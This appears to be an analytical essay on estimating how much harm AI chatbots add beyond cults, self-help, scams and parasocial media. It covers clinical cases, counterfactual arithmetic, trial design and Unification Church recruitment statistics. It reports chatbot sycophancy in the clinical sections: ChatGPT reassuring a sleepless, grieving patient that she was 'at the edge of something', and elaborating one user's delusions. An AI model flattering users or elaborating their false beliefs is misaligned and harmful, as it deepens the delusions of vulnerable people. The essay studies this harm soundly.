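# Measuring the Marginal Manipulation Risk of AI Against Cults, Self-Help, Scams and Parasocial Media

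## New harm, moved harm and the question of what AI adds

The marginal manipulation risk of AI is the expected harm from manipulation with AI available, minus the expected harm without it. The subtraction matters because people fell into delusions, joined exploitative groups and sent their savings to strangers long before chatbots existed. Newspapers, courts and psychiatric journals now describe a growing number of AI-linked cases, meaning cases of harm that involved AI use, whether or not the AI caused the harm. Some of that harm may be new, but some would have happened to the same person anyway, through a guru, an online forum, a fraudster or an untreated illness.

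One of the first cases published in a medical journal shows how hard it is to tell new harm from moved harm. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who took a prescription stimulant and had a history of depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, and through another sleepless night she pressed it to find traces of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before. She urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT at first told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but later wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that she could talk to her brother. She recovered on medication. She relapsed three months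 later, when she was off the medication, back on the stimulant and short of sleep again, although a newer version of the chatbot gave her little encouragement this time.

Without the chatbot, she would still have had the grief, the stimulant, the lost sleep and her self-described leaning towards magical thinking. A spirit medium might have given her the same reassurance, or she might have searched the web for an hour, found nothing and gone to bed. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the AI.

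### Delusion, psychosis and mania

The American diagnostic manual DSM-5 defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. People who have one cannot recognise it as a delusion. "They think it's reality," the psychiatrist James MacCabe told Time. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds that the belief must be out of the ordinary for the person's culture. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the consequence in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. If social media leads a thousand people to the same wild belief, psychiatrists class it as a conspiracy theory or religion, but if chatbots lead them to a thousand different wild beliefs, each person may qualify as delusional. Alexander wonders whether this is a real difference or just a convention for counting cases. Either way, anyone who compares chatbots with cults by counting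 diagnoses will find more illness on the AI side, partly because of how the manuals define a delusion.

Psychosis is the wider condition, a serious loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room) and thinking so disorganised that speech stops making sense. Its boundaries are unclear even to specialists. Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the main manuals list features of psychosis without defining it, and that the usual definition of delusion does not clearly distinguish delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking.

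Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy that can include delusions. A manic person hardly sleeps, talks fast and jumps from idea to idea. Losing sleep can also trigger an episode in someone prone to mania, so a conversation that lasts until morning carries some risk whatever its content. Ms. A's doctors thought manic psychosis might explain her illness. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-linked cases that look like mania with no clear delusion. In these cases, the user becomes absorbed in a joint project with the chatbot that seems hugely important to them, and stops eating and sleeping properly.

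An AI-associated delusion is a delusional belief that arises or worsens during heavy chatbot use. It is popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, prefer "associated" because it leaves the cause open, and they list three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a conscious or divine chatbot, and a romance that the user believes the chatbot returns. Definitions vary widely. Nielsen and Osler object to a 2025 definition that includes any adverse psychological symptom after intense use, because it would cover an anxious person whose insomnia got worse. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, use a narrow definition that counts only persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot have built up together. The number of cases counted will depend heavily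 on the definition used.

Reported cases mostly involve delusions. Hallucinations and disordered thought are uncommon, and accounts that include hallucinations tend to mention severe sleep loss as well. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at shifting beliefs. A chatbot's sentences can support a belief, answer a doubt about it or elaborate on it, but they have no comparable way of making someone hear a voice. Alexander draws a parallel with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person takes on the delusion of the one psychotic person they live with. He expects the second person to absorb the belief much as people absorb any belief from those around them, mostly without the other symptoms. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because someone who hears voices is likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, and accounts of the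 case then leave out the chatbot.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Much of it seems to come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, so this training rewards agreement whether or not it is correct. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, class this as a proxy failure because the rating is used as a stand-in for the user's long-term good but diverges from it.

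The word covers several behaviours, which probably differ in how much damage they do. Elaboration extends a belief that simple agreement would leave as it was. In one case that Augustin and colleagues take from press reports, a user asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and the output identified references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil, which agreement alone could not have supplied.

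### Chatbots that nobody directs, and people who use AI to deceive

In all the cases so far, nobody was trying to deceive the user. The developer wanted a popular product, the user wanted answers, and the user came to believe something false while using the product. These cases fit awkwardly under harmful manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning rather than by offering reasons and evidence. Influence can work this way even without a manipulator.

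Some cases have an obvious offender, such as a fraudster who uses a language model to write love letters to forty people at once, or a sect leader who sets up a chatbot to work on recruits. The counterfactual is the same offender with older tools, and the question is how many more people he reaches with AI and how much more he takes from each. For a chatbot that nobody directs, the counterfactual is the same user with a search engine, a forum, a preacher or nobody to talk to. An estimate for one kind of case is therefore of little use for the other. A few products fall in between. Morrin and colleagues discuss chatbots designed to bring on spiritual experiences, whose makers intend the effect and may see nothing wrong with it.

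### Four kinds of harm

In both kinds of case, AI can stand in four relations to a harm. The examples are invented.

- *Added harm* would not have occurred without AI. A retired teacher with no psychiatric history asks a chatbot about her ancestors and within two months believes that she is the heir to a secret bloodline. With a library card she would have ended up with a family tree.
- *Displaced harm* comes through AI but would otherwise have come from another source. A young man in the early stages of schizophrenia decides that his chatbot is sending him orders. Without the chatbot, he would have received them from the television.
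- *Intensified harm* would have occurred anyway, but AI makes it worse. A widower was always going to send £2,000 to a woman who exists only in a fraudster's emails. The fraudster adds an AI-generated voice, and the widower sells his house.
- *Averted harm* would have occurred without AI, and AI prevents it. A woman pastes a message from "her bank" into a chatbot, reads that it is probably a fraud and keeps her money.

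One event can involve more than one of these. If heavy chatbot use triggers an illness at age 25 that would otherwise have begun at 30, the illness is displaced harm and the five extra years of it are intensified harm.

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, describes a related clinical scheme. He and two co-authors sort cases by whether the chatbot was the catalyst of the illness, an amplifier of it, a co-author of the patient's risky plans or only the object of the delusion. He imagines a patient already developing schizophrenia who comes to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably continue, so this is displaced harm. A catalyst case is added harm, because the person was not otherwise likely to fall ill. His amplifier example is harder to place. A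 patient who is managing a known illness well starts a make-believe romance with a chatbot, stays up all night and withdraws from other people. If she would otherwise have stayed well, the relapse is added harm, whatever her medical history. If she was going to relapse anyway, the chatbot intensified the relapse. The scheme understandably has no category for averted harm, since clinicians don't see people who never fall ill.

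### Two positions

Sceptics point to the number of people who use chatbots. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, notes that about a billion people use them every week and roughly estimates that a couple of million of those users were already prone to religious delusions. Some will form delusions about the chatbot even if it did nothing to cause them, as others do about the videos that YouTube recommends. Masley thinks the trouble begins when a person becomes absorbed in mysticism or conspiracy theories, and that a search engine would have led that person to a community that encouraged them. He adds that it takes real effort to get wild statements out of ChatGPT, so anyone who manages it and then believes the result had already lost touch with reality. The clinical psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*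 that patients have always worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions, and that chatbots are the latest material. On this view, most AI-linked delusions are displaced harm.

The opposing view is that a chatbot that is always available and agrees with everything is a new kind of cause. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that delusions about technology are giving way to delusions that people build with it. A psychiatrist can truthfully tell a patient that the television is not talking to him, but a chatbot, as Torous says, does talk back. Friends who hear a strange theory get bored, worry or argue, while a chatbot can go on developing the theory for as long as the user keeps typing. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which the user voices a suspicion, the model repeats it in confident prose, and the user takes this as outside confirmation and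 brings a firmer suspicion to the next message. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue from a mathematical model that even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable. If they are right, AI adds or intensifies a good part of the harm.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Carlbring and Andersson concede that a medium that answers may change the risk, and Augustin and colleagues accept that no reported case has established causation. Masley's point that many users are vulnerable also supports the other side, since a bad influence could make those users worse. His argument depends most on substitution, the claim that the same people would have found the same encouragement elsewhere. This is plausible for someone already immersed in conspiracy forums, but less so for Ms. A, who was alone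 at night with a question about her own brother that no forum had a thread on. The other camp describes a mechanism that could work, but this doesn't establish how often it does.

### Why cults, self-help, scams and media attachment

A useful comparison requires a human source of harm that predates chatbots, is common enough to have a base rate (how often the harm occurs apart from the cause under study), and resembles AI use in some specific way. *Folie à deux* may be the closest clinical parallel, but it is too rare to help much in estimating a base rate.

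A cult demands high commitment from its members and exerts strong control over them; many sociologists call such groups new religious movements instead. Augustin and colleagues think capture by a group or cult is a better model than schizophrenia for people who were healthy before they used a chatbot. In both settings dissenting voices drop away, and some users report that a chatbot advised them to see less of their family. But a convert gets agreement from a community with its own doctrine, while a chatbot, as Morrin and colleagues note, often repeats what the user already believed.

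Self-help resembles chatbot flattery. Seminars, coaches and motivational videos encourage people to believe they have powers nobody has noticed, and Masley cites a 20-minute "affirmation video" on YouTube that repeatedly tells listeners they are gods. People also turn to both self-help and chatbots for encouragement, a plan and someone to take their problems seriously.

Scams are the natural comparison for deception by people using AI, because the offence is the same and only the tools change. Romance fraud also resembles the romantic delusions in that the victim loves someone who does not exist, but a fraudster eventually asks for money, which gives the victim a reason to become suspicious.

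The last comparison is with parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to media figures, such as a viewer's feeling of friendship with a television presenter who doesn't know them. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the idea to chatbots, which can take on whatever personality the user asks for and carry much less risk of rejection. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a presenter, replies to the user.

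## Choosing the harm, the population and the comparison

Estimating marginal risk requires choosing a harm, a population, a period and a comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials that randomly assign some people to receive AI and others not to. Its one-sentence template for reporting a result has a blank for each choice. A completed version might read that among adults who have had one psychotic episode, a year's access to a chatbot raised psychiatric admissions by so many per 100,000 compared with web search alone. Changing any of these choices can change the size of the estimate and sometimes its sign. Masley considers a billion weekly users and Torous considers patients who have reached a clinic, so each could be right about the group they consider.

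### Which harm to count

The harm could be a changed belief, an act the person regrets, lost money, a hospital admission or a death. No single outcome suits every case, since counting only lost money would miss Ms. A and counting only hospital admissions would miss the widower who sold his house.

Some researchers measure something milder than any of these. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) scores single chatbot responses for eight behaviours linked to psychological harm, such as claiming to have lived a human life or encouraging the user to replace human relationships with the chatbot. These scores are quick to collect, but a response can score badly without hurting anyone. Experiments with people go a little further. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured changes in participants' beliefs and willingness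 to commit money. They deliberately stopped short of the "significant harm" referred to in the EU's AI Act, because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical.

Severe harm is also too rare for most experiments to detect. If chatbots raised psychiatric admissions from 20 to 30 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need about 390,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, experiments that measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants.

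Researchers measure belief and hope that it predicts other outcomes. A hypothetical example shows why this is risky. Suppose that people's readiness to accept a false belief follows a bell curve, and that chatbots raise everyone's readiness by a tenth of a standard deviation. A mild outcome, such as a changed opinion, happens to anyone more than one standard deviation above the original average, and a severe outcome happens only to people three or four standard deviations above it.

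| Threshold for harm | Cases per 100,000 without AI | Cases per 100,000 with AI | Extra cases | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15,866 | 18,406 | 2,540 | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | 135 | 187 | 52 | 38% |
| 4 standard deviations | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 52% |

The same push gives a small relative rise with thousands of extra cases at the low threshold, and a large relative rise with fewer than two extra cases at the top, and either result could make a headline. This pattern assumes the push is equal for everyone. If chatbots mainly sway people with a casual interest in the occult, while those heading for psychosis would develop it anyway, the relative rise at the top would be close to zero. If they mainly affect people who are already unwell, a survey of opinions might find nothing while admissions went up. Even a flawless trial of changed opinions can leave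 the number of admissions unknown, and so give what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### Who, and for how long

In a hypothetical country with 50 million adults, 30 million use chatbots, and 300,000 of those users have had a psychotic illness. Chatbots cause 900 additional hospital admissions a year, 600 of them among users with a previous psychotic illness. The additional annual risk is 1.8 per 100,000 adults, 3 per 100,000 users and 200 per 100,000 users with a previous illness. The first figure is useful for planning hospital beds, but a psychiatrist advising a patient who has had a psychotic illness needs the third.

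An average can also hide the people who are harmed. Suppose 1,000 people in a trial take a test of how well they tell fact from fantasy, scored out of 100. After a month with a chatbot, 990 score one point higher and ten score 60 points lower. The average has risen by 0.39 points, so the chatbot looks mildly beneficial. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that researchers name the subgroups they care about in advance, but warns that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself.

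The people at highest risk are also the hardest to study. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed work on weapons or hacking, and they recruit students or professionals because they can't recruit terrorists. For manipulation, the obstacle is mostly ethical. Few ethics committees would let a researcher give a sycophantic chatbot to people with a history of psychosis, so researchers use online volunteers instead.

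The period matters too, because weekly counts don't convert easily into yearly ones. If a company finds 1,000 users with signs of delusion in one week, the yearly figure could be 1,000, if the same people stay unwell all year, or 52,000, if they are different people each week. The length of follow-up can also change how a harm is classified. If chatbot use brings an illness forward by five years, a one-year study would count it as added harm, while a ten-year study would count it as displaced and intensified harm. A study also misses any harm that takes longer to develop than the study lasts.

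### Compared with what

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people in a control group always have some technology available, so the result is "always relative to something". Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

The table below gives invented rates of serious delusion for similar people in different circumstances. With the current chatbot, the rate is 30 per 100,000 people a year.

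| Comparison | Cases per 100,000 | Difference made by the chatbot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing to consult | 5 | +25 | Is the chatbot worse than silence? |
| Web search and social media | 16 | +14 | What does conversation add for someone who would look it up anyway? |
| A human persuader | 100 | −70 | Is the chatbot more dangerous than a guru, encounter for encounter? |
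| No AI at all | 20 | +10 | How much harm does AI add to the world? |
| A safer version of the same model | 12 | +18 | How much harm could the developer prevent? |

Marginal risk, as defined at the start, is measured against a world with no AI. This comparison is the hardest to observe because people without AI would do different things. In the example, 50% would have used search and social media, 10% would have met a human persuader and 40% would have consulted nobody. The no-AI rate of 20 is the weighted average of the rates for these three groups (0.5 × 16 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 5). An experiment that compares the chatbot with only one of these alternatives therefore can't measure marginal risk unless researchers also find out how common each would have been.

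The comparison with a human persuader is the easiest to misread, because a chatbot can be far less dangerous than a guru and still add harm. In the example it does, because nine in ten of its users would never have met a guru. The estimate depends on persuasive skill combined with the chance of encountering the persuader.

A comparison with web search has to specify what the control group reads. If one group talks to a model that argues for one side and the other reads balanced articles, any difference between the groups could come from the slant or from the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that were also slanted, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the conversation.

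In the example, the safer version produces fewer cases than a world without AI, perhaps because it talks some people out of their delusions, so the preventable harm (18) is larger than the marginal harm (10). A company could show that its chatbot adds no net harm compared with a world without chatbots and still be selling a product that harms people it could easily have protected. Regulators deciding whether to require a change to a model need the comparison with the safer version more than the comparison with no AI.

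### Six steps from the debate on open models

The most widely applicable framework for marginal risk comes from a 2024 debate among researchers and officials over whether companies should release open models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security and sets out six steps for judging how much risk such models add. The steps were written for deliberate misuse, but with some changes they also apply to chatbot-reinforced delusion.

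1. *Threat identification.* The analyst names the harm, how it comes about and who is responsible. Here a chatbot elaborates on a user's false belief over days or weeks until the user can no longer doubt it. Nobody is attacking the user, so the analyst has to describe the user's vulnerability and the design of the product instead of an attacker's resources.
2. *Existing risk.* This is the rate at which similar people develop delusions without chatbots, including those who do so through groups, forums and broadcast media.
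3. *Existing defences.* Relatives, friends and doctors notice when someone's ideas turn strange. They notice less if the person discusses those ideas only with a chatbot, late at night.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst needs evidence of harm beyond what human sources would have caused and existing defences would have let through. A collection of press reports doesn't supply this, because it contains no information about what would have happened otherwise.
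5. *Ease of defending against new risks.* Developers can train models to flatter less, interrupt very long sessions or direct users to help. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can make such a change for every user at once, which is impossible for a model that people have already downloaded.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The analyst states the definition of delusion, the version of the model and the assumed share of cases that would have occurred anyway.

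Most analyses fail at step 4. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that an open model only duplicates an existing risk if it provides biological information already on Wikipedia. Open image models add risk because people can adapt them to make sexual images of a particular person without consent, which far fewer people had the skill to do with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They add that this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the risk.

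According to its own paper, the framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks. This gap matters more when assessing chatbots than when assessing most kinds of misuse. Software that makes non-consensual sexual images does nothing to prevent such images, but the same chatbot may reinforce one user's delusion and persuade another user to see a doctor.

### The arithmetic of net harm

A formula can include those averted cases. In a given country and year with AI available, the total number of cases is A + B, where A is the number of AI-linked cases and B is the number in which AI played no part.

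Without AI, the B cases would still occur. So would some of the AI-linked ones, and the displacement share, d, is the fraction of them that would have occurred anyway. The V cases that AI averted would occur as well. The total without AI is therefore B + dA + V. Subtracting it from the total with AI gives the marginal risk, M, counted in cases:

M = (A + B) − (B + dA + V) = A(1 − d) − V

B cancels out, so nobody has to count every delusion in the country, but this depends on sorting cases correctly. If a sect leader secretly uses a chatbot to write his sermons, his victims will probably be counted in B although they belong in A.

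The formula also treats all cases as equally bad. Intensified harm needs a separate term, I, which sums how much worse each displaced case was with AI than it would have been without it, in a unit such as pounds lost or weeks in hospital. I can be negative, for instance if a chatbot persuades people who were going to fall ill anyway to seek treatment sooner. If the harm from an average case is s in the same unit, the total change in harm is roughly sM + I.

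Suppose a region has 500 psychiatric admissions for delusions in a year, 100 of them AI-linked. Of those 100 patients, 70 would have been admitted anyway, so d is 0.7. Chatbots have also kept 12 other people out of hospital. Without AI there would have been 400 + 70 + 12 = 482 admissions, so M is 18. The formula also gives 100 × 0.3 − 12 = 18. Reporting all 100 AI-linked cases as the effect of AI would overstate that effect more than fivefold.

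Suppose 20 of the 70 displaced patients stayed in hospital three weeks longer because of their chatbot use, which makes I equal to 60 weeks. If an average admission lasts four weeks, the 18 net admissions account for another 72 weeks, and the total is 132. Leaving out intensified harm would omit almost half of that total.

The result is very sensitive to d. M would be 38 if d were 0.5, zero if d were 0.88, and −2 if d were 0.9. In the last case, AI would have slightly reduced the number of admissions, but the 60 extra weeks would still leave the total harm higher than without AI. Nobody can observe d or V directly, but journalists and doctors do see A, the only part of the formula that looks alarming by itself.

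Both d and V also depend on the comparison. When the comparison is a safer model, d is the share of cases that would have occurred with that model too, which may be much lower than the share that would have occurred without AI. An estimate of d from one comparison therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### When the control group uses AI too

Unlike control patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug, control participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones. Paskov and colleagues call this direct use contamination. They distinguish it from spillover, in which AI reaches the control group through other people, for example when a participant's sister passes on what ChatGPT told her.

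Contamination makes an effect look smaller than it is. At rates of 30 with the chatbot and 20 without any AI, the effect is 10. If 40% of the control group use a chatbot anyway, that group's rate rises to 24 and the apparent effect falls to 6. Researchers who record who used what can correct for this by dividing 6 by the difference in use between the groups, 0.6, which gives 10 again. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the uncorrected result first and the corrected one as a check. But the corrected figure describes only people who stop using chatbots when researchers ask them to. It leaves out those who can't or won't stop, who are probably the most important people to understand in a study of delusion or dependence.

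Some people will refuse to join a trial that might take their AI away. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had found in an earlier trial that AI slowed experienced developers down. In its second trial, which began in August 2025, developers submitted tasks and chance decided whether they could use AI for each one (METR, 2026). More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its data probably understated the benefit of AI and began to redesign the study. A trial that took chatbots away from lonely people for six months would probably have the same problem. Someone in love with a chatbot is unlikely to volunteer, and without such people the trial could miss much of the harm or comfort that chatbots bring.

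*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that some trials on biological weapons limit the control group to "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. This is increasingly difficult, because search engines now have AI built in and much new web content is AI-generated. Researchers need the older web if they want to estimate what AI as a whole adds. To estimate what chatbots add to today's alternatives, they should let the control group use the current web, including AI answers, though that baseline will keep changing as AI spreads. Reporting this second estimate as the effect of AI as a whole would understate the effect, because the control group had some AI too.

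The practitioners suggested several remedies to Paskov and colleagues, including locked-down laptops, monitoring and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. These could work for an afternoon in a laboratory, but they are much less practical over the weeks or months that a delusion may take to develop at home.

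Comparing a chatbot with a safer version of itself avoids most of these problems. Everyone gets a chatbot, so nobody has to give one up. Participants also needn't know which version they have, which matters because people who know they are using AI may react to what they expect of it. The developer has to keep both versions unchanged, and several practitioners complained that models changed without notice during a study. This is probably the cleanest experiment available, but it measures only the harm a safer version would prevent, not whether AI has made people more or less deluded than they would be without it.

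### Human alone, AI alone and both together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for any study of how much a model adds to a person's capacity to cause harm. People attempt a task with search engines and other ordinary tools, the model attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the model. Dividing the third result by the first gives the uplift ratio. Comparing the third with the second shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

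The design suits fraud fairly well. Suppose that fraudsters take £200 an hour with their old methods, an automated system takes £300 alone, and fraudsters who use the system take £500. The uplift ratio is 2.5, and because £500 is more than the system takes alone, the fraudsters still contribute something. Nobody can ethically run this experiment on real victims, so researchers need a harmless substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should first show that results on such a task predict results on similar tasks.

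The design fits badly when nobody directs the chatbot. Ms. A was not trying to do anything harmful, and she was the person harmed. The first condition could still be a night with a search engine, and the third a night with ChatGPT. But the second condition has no direct equivalent, because only a person can have a delusion. The nearest equivalent would be a score for the model's behaviour, like those in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, but that score can't go into the same ratio as a number of hospital admissions.

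The ratio is also a poor guide for manipulation because a small relative increase can harm many people. Vaccaro and colleagues mostly worry about catastrophes, such as a novice making a virus, and they suggest planning studies to detect large effects, such as a fivefold increase. In the invented region with 500 admissions instead of 482, the ratio is 1.04. A study designed to find a fivefold increase would almost certainly miss this, but the same increase across a country with fifty such regions would put 900 more people in hospital every year.

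## Human base rates: cults, high-pressure groups and self-help

As with chatbots, the rate of harm from a human group depends on which population is used as the denominator. A religious movement might approach half the students in a city, bring a few thousand people to its centres, keep a few dozen of them and seriously harm some of those. Much of the disagreement over cults is about which of these populations to use.

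The fullest records concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. In the 1970s its young Western followers, whom the press called Moonies, sold flowers in the street for long hours and married near-strangers at mass weddings. The church recruited through residential workshops, so researchers could count how many people arrived, went home and stayed.

### From first contact to lasting membership

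*Research on Destructive Cults* (Langone, 1993) summarises a survey of 1,000 high school students around San Francisco. Of these, 54% said that a cult recruiter had approached them at least once, but only sixteen students (1.6%) said they currently belonged to a cult. Langone gives the membership figure as 3%, which is the share among students whom a recruiter had approached. Some of the sixteen are odd cases, since the groups they named ranged from Hare Krishna to the Ku Klux Klan.

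Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, gave psychological tests to 104 people going through a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops in the United States. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Because that is only nine people, the long-run rate at such workshops could easily have been 5% or 15%.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, ran the larger study, in Britain. She negotiated for about two years before starting because she insisted on independent funding and a complete membership list. She then lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time and tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area during 1979. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who joined left of their own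 accord within two years.

Other writers report these results differently. A 1984 review of her book in The Spectator gives 10% joining for more than a week and 4% still full-time members two years later. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of quotations from the literature, includes two other versions. Bob and Gretchen Passantino, who reject the theory of cult mind control, give 8% and under 4%. The economist Laurence Iannaccone gives "fewer than 25%" joining for more than a week and 5% remaining full-time after one year. Barker herself writes that 90% did not join and that most of the other 10% left within two years, so fewer than 5% stayed that long. This is consistent with the 4% figure and with Iannaccone's 5% after one year. His "fewer than 25%" is also consistent with her 10%, but it is much less precise.

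Many more people visited one of the movement's centres but never attended a workshop. Iannaccone reports that fewer than one visitor in 200 was still in the movement two years later. Barker wrote in 1989 that at least 999 of every 1,000 people who visited a centre in 1979 had resisted by the mid-1980s. Both figures can be right because members kept leaving. Iannaccone's figure also allows a rough estimate of the number of visitors. If about 40 workshop guests were still members after two years, and they made up fewer than one in 200 visitors, at least 8,000 people visited a centre, or eight for every workshop guest.

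Turnover on this scale makes it hard to count members. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners contacted the station, including the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against the movement, who said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, because hundreds of people may join a movement over the years while it never has more than 150 members at once. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that people were more likely to count converts than defectors. Neither the movement, which wanted to look successful, nor its opponents, who wanted it to look dangerous, had much reason to correct the total. She doubts that the movement ever had more than a few thousand members in the West.

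### What a 90% refusal rate can show

Many parents and journalists explained these conversions as brainwashing, a set of techniques supposed to override a person's ability to choose. Some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult converts and held them until they renounced the faith. According to *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), psychologists and psychiatrists supplied most of the academic support for the theory, while most sociologists dismissed it.

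In *In God's Name*, Barker describes how she tested the theory that the workshop environment alone turned guests into Moonies. Guests spent a weekend cut off from the outside world. They had little chance to talk among themselves without a member present, and were often accompanied even to the bathroom. If the theory were right, every guest should have joined. Nine in ten went home instead, and most converts later left without help, so the techniques were not irresistible and their effects were not irreversible.

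Critics of cults draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They find it remarkable that almost 4% of the guests took up full-time missionary work after a short workshop. They point out that only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered the call to come forward, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. Langone says irresistible brainwashing is a caricature that critics of cults never defended. He says cults work by deceiving people and making them dependent, and that their success varies with the person and the circumstances.

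Barker's figures refute the theory that deprogrammers gave parents. This mattered because the average convert would probably have left within two years anyway, and some of those whom deprogrammers seized went back more fanatical. But the figures don't refute Langone's version. A medicine that led 4% of patients to abandon their careers would be taken off sale even if the other 96% felt fine. The proportion who join can't show whether the workshops had a weak effect on everyone or a strong effect on a few.

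The 4% doesn't give the critics much support either. People who give up a weekend to hear about a new religion are already unusual, and some of them were looking for something to join. The comparison with Billy Graham doesn't help, since coming forward at a rally is a much smaller step than living in a religious community, and a stadium crowd is full of people who are already Christians. Neither side knows how many people would have become full-time members of some other movement without the workshop. Suppose the Church had turned away half of its applicants at random. If 3% of those people had ended up as full-time members of another movement, the workshop would account for one of the four percentage points, and if none had, it would account for all four.

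Nobody ran that experiment, but Barker came closest by comparing joiners with non-joiners and with outsiders of similar age and background. Field's record of her data lists questionnaires from 224 members and 217 workshop attendees. Such a comparison can show who is inclined to join, but it can't separate the workshop's effect on people from what they were like beforehand. Barker also met a few members who had joined after reading the movement's scripture, without attending a workshop.

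Some of the disagreement is about what counts as coercion, which join rates can't settle. Anthony and Robbins object that critics of cults treat psychological pressure as if it were physical captivity, while Langone's side complains that sociologists recognise coercion only at gunpoint. Some sociologists who accept the idea of brainwashing use it to explain how groups keep members rather than how they recruit them. The London evidence fits poorly with that view, because the movement was so bad at keeping people.

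London may not have been typical. Langone (2005) singles out the Church's camp at Booneville in California, where recruitment was systematic and relatively effective, and mentions that some English Moonies regarded the Americans as fanatics. Other groups recruited quite differently. Barker's 4% is a good estimate for one branch of one movement in one year, but both sides have applied it to cults in general.

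### Who joins

Among the people who stayed to the end of the workshops Galanter studied, those who joined the Church had weaker personal ties outside it than those who dropped out late, but they held its beliefs no more strongly and felt no closer to the group. Among people who already believed, membership may therefore have depended on their outside ties. Such ties could also matter with chatbots, which people often use alone, but a comparison of nine converts with about twenty late dropouts is weak evidence for this.

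In other respects the converts were fairly ordinary. Barker found that they were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and often wanted a religious answer to the world's problems. Richardson also notes in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that young people in new religions were often more affluent and better educated than their peers. Barker's 1986 review found little evidence from psychological tests that joiners were abnormally weak or disturbed. In an early paper, Barker allowed that psychosis or brainwashing might explain some memberships, but only an insignificant share.

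Langone estimates that about a third of members were psychologically disturbed before they joined, and that people tend to join during periods of stress or transition. He treats earlier therapy or counselling as evidence of disturbance, and the proportion of members who had it ranges from 7% to 62% across the studies he cites. Plenty of educated young Americans in the 1970s saw a counsellor without being seriously ill, so his estimate is compatible with normal test scores. But if a third of members arrived with a history of distress, some of the distress in former members is probably displaced harm.

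### Harm to members and former members

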